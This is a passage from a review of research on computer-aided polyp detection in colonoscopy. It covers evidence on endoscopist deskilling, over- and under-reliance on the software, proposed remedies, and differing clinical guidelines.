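Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason. A centre whose detection rate was unusually high by chance in the first period will tend to have a lower rate in the second. This could explain why the centres with the highest initial rates fell most, but it does not explain the overall fall well. The centres were included because they had joined ACCEPT, so there is no reason to expect that their first-period rates were high by chance. The differences between the four centres' changes are also about as large as chance would produce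 with so few patients per centre.

### Were the patients the same?

Randomising by date makes AI days comparable with non-AI days, but it doesn't make the periods before and after the software arrived comparable. On 1 January 2022, between the two periods, Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The centres used the free capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, including those done with AI.

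The differences the team recorded between the two periods don't explain the fall in the ADR. Patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median of 59 years compared with 62), which would lower the ADR, but more of them were men (45.4% compared with 38.0%), which would raise it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the ADR by six points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by almost 30 points, and the shift was probably much smaller, given the medians. Adjusting for patient differences only changed the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.69.

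Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. In the adjusted analysis, the team distinguished only between alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, and everything else. Patients from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age or sex. The records also lacked withdrawal times, so the team couldn't check whether the endoscopists had started to hurry.

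In the first period, the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations, which would be a remarkable coincidence if each had counted every eligible patient over about three months. The numbers look more like a target of 200 per centre, although the paper describes no target and says that the team included all diagnostic colonoscopies. If there was a target, the way the centres chose those patients could have affected the initial ADR.

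### The days when the AI was on

The ADR on AI days was 25.3% (186 of 734), also lower than the 28.4% the same group of doctors achieved before they had the software. This drop could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02).

The ADR on AI days gives a rough test of the explanations. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which ENDO-AID raised the ADR by a relative 20% or so. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, the ADR on AI days should have been about 28.4% × 1.2, or 34%. If the only change was that the new patients had fewer adenomas, so that a normal search without AI found them in 22.4% of patients, it should have been about 22.4% × 1.2, or 27%.

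If instead the patients were the same but the doctors had become worse at recognising polyps, the software would have marked many of the polyps they had begun to overlook and added more than its usual 20%. The ADR on AI days should then have been between 27% and 34%.

The actual ADR on AI days, 25.3%, best fits a change in the patients. It also fits endoscopists handling the endoscope less thoroughly on all days, since the software can't mark a polyp that never comes into view. It fits a loss of recognition alone least well. But its standard confidence interval, about 22% to 28.5%, overlaps with the lower end of the range expected from a loss of recognition alone, so the test is only suggestive.

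Other before-and-after studies have also had puzzling results. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Levy and colleagues in which the ADR at a busy centre fell after CADe was introduced, even though the doctors were using it. Either the software lowers detection in some clinics while it is running, or comparisons between periods pick up changes that have little to do with it.

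### Do weakened control groups inflate the benefit of AI?

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit of CADe in randomised trials. In many trials, the same doctors examine patients with and without the software. If working with AI makes them less effective without it, the control group no longer represents ordinary care, and some of the extra adenomas found with the software only make up for a loss it caused. In Poland, doctors did better on AI days than on non-AI days, but worse on both than before they had the software.

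This is a real weakness in the design of such trials, but it probably explains only a small part of the benefit. If weakened controls were the main source of the benefit, the gap between AI days and non-AI days should have been unusually large in Poland, where the unaided ADR fell by six points. The gap was only 2.9 points, compared with about eight in the pooled trials. The true gap may have been larger, though, since a standard confidence interval for it runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 7.4.

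The Veterans study is more informative because its control facilities had no devices, so their doctors could not have come to depend on CADe there. Calafiore reports that the ADR at the equipped facilities also rose by about four points from the period before the devices arrived (confidence interval 3.5 to 4.7). AI cannot have weakened the doctors' performance before they had it, so a weakened baseline can't explain this rise.

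The gain relative to the control facilities was 4.9 points, about three points less than in the pooled trials. Weakened control groups in the trials could explain some of that difference, but so could doctors leaving the device off, because the equipped facilities' figures include examinations done without it. If unaided performance declined at those facilities, the 4.9-point gain already reflects that loss.

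### Three years at a Japanese hospital

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had CADe in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The endoscopists therefore worked both with and without the software, as in Poland, but for much longer.

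The team used propensity score matching to select, from 5,717 eligible patients, 2,356 examined with CADe and 2,356 examined without it. This method uses recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's chance of being in the CADe group, then pairs patients from the two groups who had similar chances. It can balance only the characteristics the researchers recorded.

They tracked the ADR with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether a doctor is doing better or worse than expected. In a simple version with an expected ADR of 25%, an examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total and one that finds none subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients ends at +5, and one who finds them in 20 ends at −5. A steady decline in skill would therefore bend the curve of this total downwards.

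Examinations without CADe showed no such decline. ADR improved over time among endoscopists who had started at 25% or higher before CADe was introduced, and it did not change significantly among those who had started below 25%. Regression to the mean would have lowered the first group's ADR and raised the second group's, so it can't explain this pattern.

The main difficulty is that doctors may improve with experience over three years. If an endoscopist gained four points of ADR from practice and lost four from relying on AI, their ADR would stay flat and the loss would be hidden. To measure it, the researchers would have needed similar endoscopists who never used CADe. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection about the long study period in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

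*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the results reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the CADe system and that none of the endoscopists were beginners. It also contrasts the study with the Polish one, but wrongly says that the Polish study found the largest fall among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 of the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

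#### Did doctors find more cancers without AI?

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, the British doctors Henry and East drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. They point out that the group without CADe had significantly higher detection rates for adenomas of 6 to 9 millimetres, adenomas of 10 millimetres or more, adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (cells that look close to cancer), and invasive cancers. The rate for cancers was more than twice as high. They suggest that CADe may distract endoscopists from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

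Henry and East also question whether a higher ADR means the same thing when it comes from using software. They regard a high ADR as a sign of a careful doctor who inspects the whole bowel, but software can raise it by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view. A stable ADR therefore gives only limited reassurance that the doctor searched well.

In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team acknowledges the differences but notes that the numbers were small and that the overall detection rate for advanced growths was similar (4.1% with CADe and 4.7% without). The cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, and the team argues that endoscopists hardly need software to notice growths of that size. The team considers unrecorded differences between the patients a more likely explanation.

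The figures in the reply raise a further problem for the objection, because the percentages don't fit two equal groups of 2,356 patients:

| Finding | With CADe | Without CADe | Rates if each group had 2,356 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) | 3.1% and 3.4% |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) | 0.7% and 1.3% |

The published percentages imply totals of about 2,400 with CADe and 1,720 without, which are probably counts of lesions, not patients. If so, the percentages give the share of all detected lesions that were dangerous. That share falls if doctors find more harmless lesions and the same number of dangerous ones.

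The difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears when measured per patient. The difference in cancers remains, but it is less striking than the published *P* value of 0.001 suggests. If cancers were equally likely in both groups, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 would occur about 4% of the time. The two groups in the CADILLAC trial also had nearly identical rates of advanced growths and cancers, which is hard to reconcile with distraction.

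### After the software has gone

The Polish and Japanese endoscopists continued to use AI for some of their patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues studied what happened once doctors had stopped using it altogether. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian outpatient clinics worked first without CADe, then with GI Genius, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The team analysed 5,013 examinations that they performed between November 2021 and June 2025. Six of the endoscopists were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

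The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national quality register uses this figure because it doesn't require a pathologist's result. It includes serrated lesions, which the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in the Polish study left out, but it depends on the endoscopist's estimate of each polyp's size.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
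|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group did significantly worse after CADe than before it. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, which excludes a very large loss but not a moderate one. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside this interval, but its own interval is wide, and the difference between the two studies could be due to chance.

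The Norwegian outcome may also have been insensitive to the kind of decline seen in the Polish doctors. In Poland, the overall ADR fell while the detection of advanced adenomas held steady, so many of the missed adenomas may have been tiny. If an endoscopist began to overlook 3-millimetre adenomas, their ADR would fall but the Norwegian figure wouldn't change.

CADe didn't raise the experienced group's detection rate while it was running, either. These doctors may have paid little attention to its marks, like the late-career endoscopists whom Barkun and colleagues interviewed in Canada. If they never relied on the software, removing it would have affected them little, and their stable results would not show that doctors who do rely on it would avoid a decline.

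The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% among the less experienced endoscopists mostly reflects a change in who performed the examinations, rather than a lasting benefit. The three of the seven who had started with the lowest detection rates performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. For the other four, the rate was 37.5% before CADe and 38.8% after it. Patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease, in which doctors found polyps less often. After adjustment, the increase almost disappeared.

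These endoscopists were also still learning. Their last-phase examinations took place an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones. Practice should have improved their detection over that time, so the lack of a clear improvement could mean that CADe slowed their learning. It could equally mean that detection improves little after the first few hundred colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' ADRs did not change after their first 300.

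### Doctors who train with AI

Trainees who use AI may never develop the skills that experienced doctors could lose. According to Calafiore, an editorial that accompanied the Veterans study warned that CADe could become a crutch for trainees and hide gaps in their ability until they have to work without it.

Orzeszko and colleagues compared six endoscopists in Poland who had finished their training, which required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Three had trained with ENDO-AID and three without it. The team examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist performed without AI.

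Contrary to the concern raised in the editorial, the ADR was higher among the doctors who had trained with AI (35.5%) than among the others (30.3%). The AI-trained doctors also found sessile lesions in more patients (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They took about a minute longer to withdraw the endoscope, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these doctors had learned to inspect the bowel in more detail because of frequent alerts during training.

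The 6,000 patients make the comparison look more precise than it is, because patients of the same doctor share that doctor's habits and talent. The study largely compares three doctors with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If the ADRs of newly trained doctors have a standard deviation of only 5 points, two randomly chosen groups of three will typically differ by about 4 points. The 5.3-point difference in this study could easily have arisen from such chance differences between doctors. The study also doesn't describe random assignment to the two kinds of training, so more motivated trainees may have ended up in one group.

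The study found no sign that training with AI hinders the development of unaided skill, but it was too small to rule this out. Okumura's team mention the study in their reply, alongside the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues and a retrospective study by Takasu, Kogure and colleagues (2025), *Impact of introducing artificial intelligence on colonoscopy*. They think these studies differ too much in period, population and method to support a definite conclusion.

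### Lost skill or less effort?

If the fall in detection in the Polish study was a real effect of AI, lost skill is not the most likely cause. The endoscopists performed 734 diagnostic examinations with AI in the period the team analysed, or about 39 each. They also had some exposure to AI in the excluded examinations and the screening trial. Even so, it would be surprising if a few months of occasional use had erased a visual skill that each of them had built up through more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

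Effort can change much faster than skill. Although the title of their paper refers to deskilling, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who grow used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which is a change in effort or attention. As support, they cite the reduced eye movement in the Würzburg experiment and a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected help from a computer. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on their paper, also describes doctors becoming less vigilant once the AI is off.

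The eye-tracking result is indirect support at best, because it comes from searches with the software running, whereas the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas when it was off. It could explain the drop only if the doctors kept their search habits from AI days on days without the software.

The timing of the unaided examinations affects which explanation a study can test. A doctor who works without AI on alternate days may carry over search habits from the days with it, or may treat the days without it as second-rate. If a doctor hasn't used AI for months, they have had time to return to searching as they did before, so any remaining deficit is more likely to be lost skill.

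| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Unaided detection | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | On days between AI days | Fell | A change in the patients |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | In rooms without AI, over three years | Stable or improved | Growing experience hid a loss |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | After they had stopped using AI | No clear change | Outcome ignored tiny polyps |
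| Orzeszko and colleagues, Poland | After training with AI | Higher than after conventional training | Differences between six individuals |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this difference in timing could explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. They propose that exposure to CADe does reduce unaided detection, but that the effect fades after doctors stop using it. This fits a temporary loss of effort, and would mean that the experienced Norwegian doctors had recovered by the last phase. Yuichi Mori took part in both studies.

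The Japanese results don't fit this account so easily. Those endoscopists also switched between examinations with and without AI, for three years instead of three months, yet their unaided detection didn't decline. Either regular switching doesn't always reduce effort, or growing experience concealed the reduction. The hospital may also have differed in relevant ways, such as how closely it monitored its doctors' detection rates.

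The September 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. It cites one observational study as evidence that endoscopists detect less without AI after a period of using it, and one prospective trial as evidence against this. *Augmentation or erosion*, published the following month, concludes that studies like the Polish one do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

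Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. Half the doctors would work unaided before any exposure to AI, and the other half after it. Because both groups would work during the same months, an event such as the suspension of a screening programme would affect them equally.

Such a trial would show whether unaided detection falls, but not why. To find out why, researchers could also test the doctors on recorded clips, without AI, before and after the months of using it. Most people try hard when they know they are taking a test. If the doctors found fewer adenomas in patients but did as well as before on the clips, the likely cause would be reduced effort or poorer handling of the endoscope. If they also did worse on the clips, they would probably have lost some of their ability to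 recognise polyps.

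## What reduces over-reliance and under-reliance?

Nobody has yet shown that any remedy changes how much endoscopists rely on AI while they examine patients. A few measures, such as a cuff that flattens the folds of the bowel, raise detection in trials, but they would also help an endoscopist who never trusted the software. Support for the other remedies comes from experiments with mammograms or from expert opinion.

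| Remedy | Error it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the AI's diagnosis late | Under-reliance, perhaps also over-reliance | A registered endoscopy trial without results; one mammogram study |
| Hiding very brief marks | Alarm fatigue and distraction | Proposed, with indirect support from endoscopy |
| Warning users that the AI makes mistakes | Over-reliance | Mammogram experiments with untrained people |
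| Adding a cuff to the endoscope | Exposure failure | Randomised trials in patients |
| Teaching endoscopists about bias | Both | Expert opinion |
| Regular work without AI | Deskilling | Proposed |
| Tracking each doctor's ADR | None directly, but it could reveal harm | Expert opinion |

A good remedy has to make doctors more selective about when they follow the AI, because one that simply makes them more sceptical can backfire. In the Barrett's oesophagus experiment, endoscopists corrected 86 wrong answers after seeing correct AI output and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones after seeing incorrect output, a net gain of 66. If a warning had reduced both kinds of change by a fifth, the net gain would have been about 53.

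### Showing the AI's answer late

A doctor who sees the AI's label immediately may never form an independent opinion. Delaying the label is one form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which are measures that make people think before they accept or reject advice.

Researchers in Norway and Spain have registered a trial of this idea for CADx (NCT07158203). According to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes registry entries, 70 endoscopists will each diagnose 100 polyps of 5 millimetres or less from 15-second videos. Half of the endoscopists, chosen at random, will see GI Genius's suggestion throughout each video. The other half will see it only in the last three seconds, after 12 seconds to judge the polyp without it. The main outcome is sensitivity for neoplastic polyps among diagnoses made with high confidence.

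The researchers say they aim to reduce under-reliance, which they blame for the disappointing results of doctors who use CADx. But the registry entry also cites a 2021 study of cognitive forcing as a remedy for over-reliance, and a delay could either raise or lower reliance on the AI. An endoscopist who has already made a diagnosis may stick to it when the AI disagrees, or may take the disagreement as a reason to look again.

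Delaying the label also means it is on screen for less time. Endoscopists in earlier experiments trusted a label more when it stayed steady, and steady labels were more often right. Someone who sees the label for three seconds instead of 15 has less chance to notice it change. If the two groups differ, the cause could be the later start or the shorter viewing time.

Sensitivity can also rise without any improvement in judgement, because an endoscopist who calls more polyps neoplastic will catch more of the neoplastic ones. The researchers therefore plan to calculate *d′*, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart:

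*d′* = *z*(neoplastic polyps called neoplastic) − *z*(harmless polyps called neoplastic)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. An endoscopist who labels 84% of neoplastic polyps and 16% of harmless ones "neoplastic" has a *d′* of 2. So does one who gives that label to 93% and 31%. The second endoscopist is no better at telling the polyps apart, and has higher sensitivity only because they are more willing to call a polyp neoplastic.

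The registry entry dates from September 2025 and lists the trial as not yet recruiting, although the researchers had planned to finish that December. They do not appear to have published any results.

The closest completed test comes from mammography. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers when they examined the image before seeing the computer's marks than when the marks were there from the start.

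Delaying the software's output would be hard with CADe, because a polyp may pass out of view in a second or two. If the software waited the roughly three seconds that unaided participants needed in Würzburg, many polyps would already be out of view. Delay suits CADx better, because the endoscopist has already found the polyp and can hold the camera on it. It would also suit capsule endoscopy, where a reader could go through the whole recording before checking the software's selection.

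### Hiding very brief marks

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) has published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, in which Mori, Kopylov and colleagues propose limiting on-screen alarms and reducing false marks to counter automation bias. One way to do this is to hide detections that last only a fraction of a second.

The software can't predict how long a detection will last, so to hide those shorter than half a second, it has to wait half a second before drawing any box, including the correct ones. That delay would usually be acceptable. GI Genius marked polyps about 1.8 seconds before participants in Würzburg found them unaided, so most of that lead would remain. The delay would matter more for polyps that cross the screen quickly or that the software detects only intermittently.

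Such a filter should help reduce under-reliance, because a larger share of the remaining marks would be correct. Its effect on over-reliance is less certain. Fewer false marks would mean fewer needless interruptions and less temptation to remove normal tissue, but people may also search less carefully when an aid rarely errs, as Skitka's flight simulation suggests.

The best evidence from patients comes from the Seoul comparison of two versions of one system, but those versions also differed in their training data. A cleaner trial would run the same network with and without the filter.

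Sound may matter too. Pedersen and colleagues report that some participants in the Norwegian study found the audible alert especially disturbing, while the box did not bother them as much. Muting the alert is easy, but a doctor looking at another part of the screen might then miss a correct mark.

### Telling users that the software makes mistakes

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested whether a warning makes people rely less on a computer's marks. They ran three experiments, each with 40 people who had no training in reading mammograms. Participants learned to recognise a few example tumours, then searched mammograms into which the researchers had pasted one of them.

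A red box surrounded the tumour in 60% of the images that contained one. In another 20% the box was in the wrong place, and in the last 20% there was no box. A quarter of the tumour-free images also had a box.

In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The others read that the boxes could make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This mild warning made no difference.

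The second experiment used stronger wording. One group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used, while the other read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. The warned group missed fewer tumours when the box was in the wrong place, and reported fewer tumours in normal images that had a box. When the box was correct, they missed no more tumours than the other group.

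The evidence for each improvement alone was weak (*P* = 0.04 and 0.03), but it was much stronger for *d′*, which combines the two.

In the third experiment, only 10% of the 1,000 images contained a tumour, a rate closer to that of real screening. The strong warning again reduced false alarms, but it no longer reduced misses. In all three experiments, people made more mistakes when a box was wrong, even after reading that they should ignore the boxes.

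No group received neutral instructions, so some of the difference in the second and third experiments may have come from the praise making one group more dependent on the boxes, rather than from the warning given to the other. That would still be useful to know, since Kunar and Watson expect most marketing to dwell on the benefits of such systems. But a hospital that never oversold the software would then gain little by adding a warning.

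The results also provide little evidence about cases where the AI marks nothing. When a tumour was present and there was no box, the warned group did no better than the other group. They found more tumours only when a box marked the wrong place. The equivalent in colonoscopy is a false mark on a fold while a polyp crosses another part of the screen. That is a real risk, but a different one from searching less carefully because the screen shows no marks.

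Kunar and Watson recommend telling professionals plainly about the drawbacks of computer-aided detection (CADe) and training them to recognise when the marks are likely to be wrong. Telling doctors to ignore the marks would hardly be practical once a hospital has bought the software. Endoscopists see 20 or more false marks in an examination, so a general reminder that the software errs would add little and might encourage them to dismiss correct marks. It would probably be more useful to tell them which lesions their version tends to leave unmarked, so that they know where to search hardest. Nobody seems to have tested such a warning, and it would need revising with each software update.

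### Bringing more of the bowel into view

If a doctor who relies on CADe looks less carefully behind folds, a mucosa-exposure device such as Endocuff Vision can partly compensate.

*Combination of Mucosa-Exposure Device and Computer-Aided Detection for Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (2023) reports a randomised trial of 1,316 patients at six centres in Italy and Switzerland. Endoscopists used GI Genius in every examination and added the Endocuff Vision cuff in half of them.

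| Result | CADe alone | CADe with cuff |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 44.0% | 49.6% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Average withdrawal time | 8.96 minutes | 9.01 minutes |

The cuff helped endoscopists find an adenoma in about one more patient in every 18. It did not lengthen the examination or clearly change the number of needless removals, nor did it improve detection of advanced adenomas or serrated lesions.

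*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy With or Without Mucosal Exposure Device* pooled three such trials with 2,404 patients and found a similar gain in ADR, from 48% without the cuff to 54% with it. Endoscopists also found advanced adenomas in slightly more patients with the cuff (12.3% compared with 10%), but this difference could be due to chance.

The cuff does not help everywhere. *Effect of a distal attachment cuff on adenoma detection rate* describes a Spanish trial without AI in 1,437 patients, in which the ADR was 55.8% with Endocuff Vision and 54.3% without. The Spanish endoscopists may already have been examining the folds thoroughly. They found more adenomas per patient with the cuff (1.60 compared with 1.35, *P* = 0.03), though the researchers did not count this as an improvement. Attempts to pass the endoscope into the end of the small bowel succeeded less often with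 the cuff (64.3% compared with 86.5%).

These trials measured what endoscopists found but not how they searched, so they can't show whether the cuff helps most when a doctor has become careless. The cuff doesn't help a doctor who has stopped watching the screen.

Endoscopists can also expose more of the bowel without a device, for example by taking longer, turning the patient or bending the tip of the endoscope back on itself. NZSG's *Clinical Trial Published in JGHF* (2026) describes a randomised trial of ENDO-AID in 776 patients that recorded the use of such techniques. The 26 endoscopists chose when to use them, so the trial can't show how much each technique adds to CADe.

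Other software monitors the examination itself. Mori and colleagues cite systems that check for blind spots in the stomach or assess the quality of an examination, and they report that skilled operators can find more lesions with such help. The gaze guidance that raised the ADR in the EYE-SIGHT trial is another example. Both kinds of software show the doctor whether anyone has looked at an area, which the absence of a CADe alert does not. It is unknown whether they correct the habits of doctors who use CADe.

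### Training endoscopists to work with AI

The ESGE curriculum is the most detailed guidance on using AI in endoscopy. Its 25-member task force searched for evidence, found no suitable prospective studies, and wrote six statements based on expert opinion. In an anonymous vote in February 2025, 90% to 99% of participants agreed with each statement.

Three of the statements concern preparation. Endoscopists should be competent in standard endoscopy, understand the basic concepts of AI, and have practical training with approved systems. Two concern reliance. Endoscopists should know about biases such as automation bias and algorithm aversion, and their training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI. The last is that departments should monitor measures such as the ADR before, during and after they introduce a system.

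To counter algorithm aversion, the curriculum also recommends becoming familiar with the software and setting realistic expectations, based on knowledge of the data developers used to train and test it. An endoscopist who expects 20 false marks may be less likely to lose trust in the software after the fifth. Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people with more experience of AI assistance judged its decisions more favourably. However, the Stanford results showed that a favourable opinion of AI does not guarantee good use of it.

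Another suggestion is to make the AI's reasoning easier to see. The heat map in the Barrett's experiment did not overcome under-reliance, but it showed only where the AI detected a problem, not why. A fuller explanation might work better.

Mori and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to eliminate these biases. They write that no study, in endoscopy or beyond, has addressed training in how to interact with AI. This claim is fair for endoscopy but slightly too strong overall, since Kunar and Watson tested instructions on how to treat a computer's marks. Knowing about a bias may not prevent it, and the mild warning in the mammogram experiments had no effect.

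The curriculum makes no recommendation on whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basics. A registered randomised trial listed on Syfrah should help answer this question. Trainees will learn colonoscopy with or without CADe, and the researchers will measure their adenoma miss rate after the first year and again after the groups swap. Random assignment would remove a major weakness of the Polish comparison of six newly trained doctors, if enough trainees take part.

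### Working without AI and tracking each doctor

Existing studies give little support to the idea that regular work without AI might keep doctors practiced at finding lesions themselves. The Polish endoscopists whose ADR fell were already working without AI on many days, and so were the Japanese endoscopists whose detection held steady. Alternating between working with and without AI therefore does not always prevent a decline, and nobody has compared doctors who alternate with doctors who use AI all the time.

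Unaided examinations can also reveal a decline that the software would otherwise hide, because a doctor's ADR with CADe may stay high while their unaided ADR falls. Mori and colleagues suggest that departments stop using the software for a period after introducing it, to see how it has affected their endoscopists. They say that departments may consider withdrawing the AI if it has done harm.

A decline in one doctor's ADR is hard to detect because the rate is very noisy. By a standard calculation, if a doctor's true ADR fell from 28% to 22%, about the size of the drop in Poland, a department would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before the fall and 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A doctor who performs 400 colonoscopies a year, one in five of them without AI, would take ten years to reach 800 unaided examinations.

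In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues compared 13 endoscopists' performance in the phases before and after CADe, and classed six as having lost skill, five as having gained it and two as unchanged. One experienced endoscopist's detection rate for polyps of at least 5 millimetres fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, so a manager who acted on such figures might retrain a doctor whose rate had fallen only by chance.

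Departments can measure a fall in unaided detection more reliably by pooling results across doctors. Twenty doctors who each did 80 unaided examinations a year would supply 1,600, enough to detect a six-percentage-point fall in the group's detection rate if the department had as many from an earlier period. Choosing the unaided days at random would keep doctors from reserving them for easy patients, but it would not correct for changes in the patients from one year to the next.

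Working without AI can also lead to missed adenomas. If CADe raises the ADR by eight percentage points, a doctor who leaves it off for 80 patients will miss adenomas in about six patients who would otherwise have had one detected. Most of those adenomas would be tiny. Tests on recorded clips would avoid this harm to patients but might not reveal a loss of effort.

### What the guidelines say

Three panels gave different advice on CADe in 2025, although they drew on much of the same evidence. The ESGE panel recommended it, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation, and the BMJ panel recommended against it, as The Hospitalist reports.

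*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, the ESGE statement, gives the figures behind the disagreement. A computer model estimated that CADe would reduce bowel cancers over ten years from 82 to 71 per 10,000 patients, and deaths from 15 to 13. It would also put 635 more patients per 10,000 into follow-up programmes, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The model relied on observational data linking doctors' ADRs to cancer, and that link may not hold for a rise in ADR caused by software.

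Thirteen of the 19 voting ESGE panellists thought that most well-informed patients would accept this trade-off, but they called their recommendation weak.

Over-reliance and deskilling appear to have had little influence on these decisions. The ESGE panel took its clinical question and evidence tables from the BMJ panel, and the outcomes it lists include cancers, deaths, adenomas, needless removals and complications, but not doctors' performance without AI. Its members voted in December 2024, before the Polish study appeared.

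*AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, 2025) comes somewhat closer to the subject by including evidence on how far healthcare providers trust AI. But in passages quoted by Healio (2025), the AGA authors stress the harm of overdiagnosis and the extra follow-up it causes. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* lists gaps in the evidence, including costs, patients' preferences and hard-to-detect polyps, but does not mention over-reliance or deskilling.

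England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has since taken a more conditional approach. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allows the health service to use six CADe systems for four years while their manufacturers gather more evidence. Doctors may use these systems only as an aid, and CADx only in research. NICE asks for evidence on adenoma detection by polyp type and size, later cancers and clinical management. It does not ask for data on unaided detection, which hospitals could collect during the same four years.

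Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of it. Under a 2026 amendment, this duty will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.
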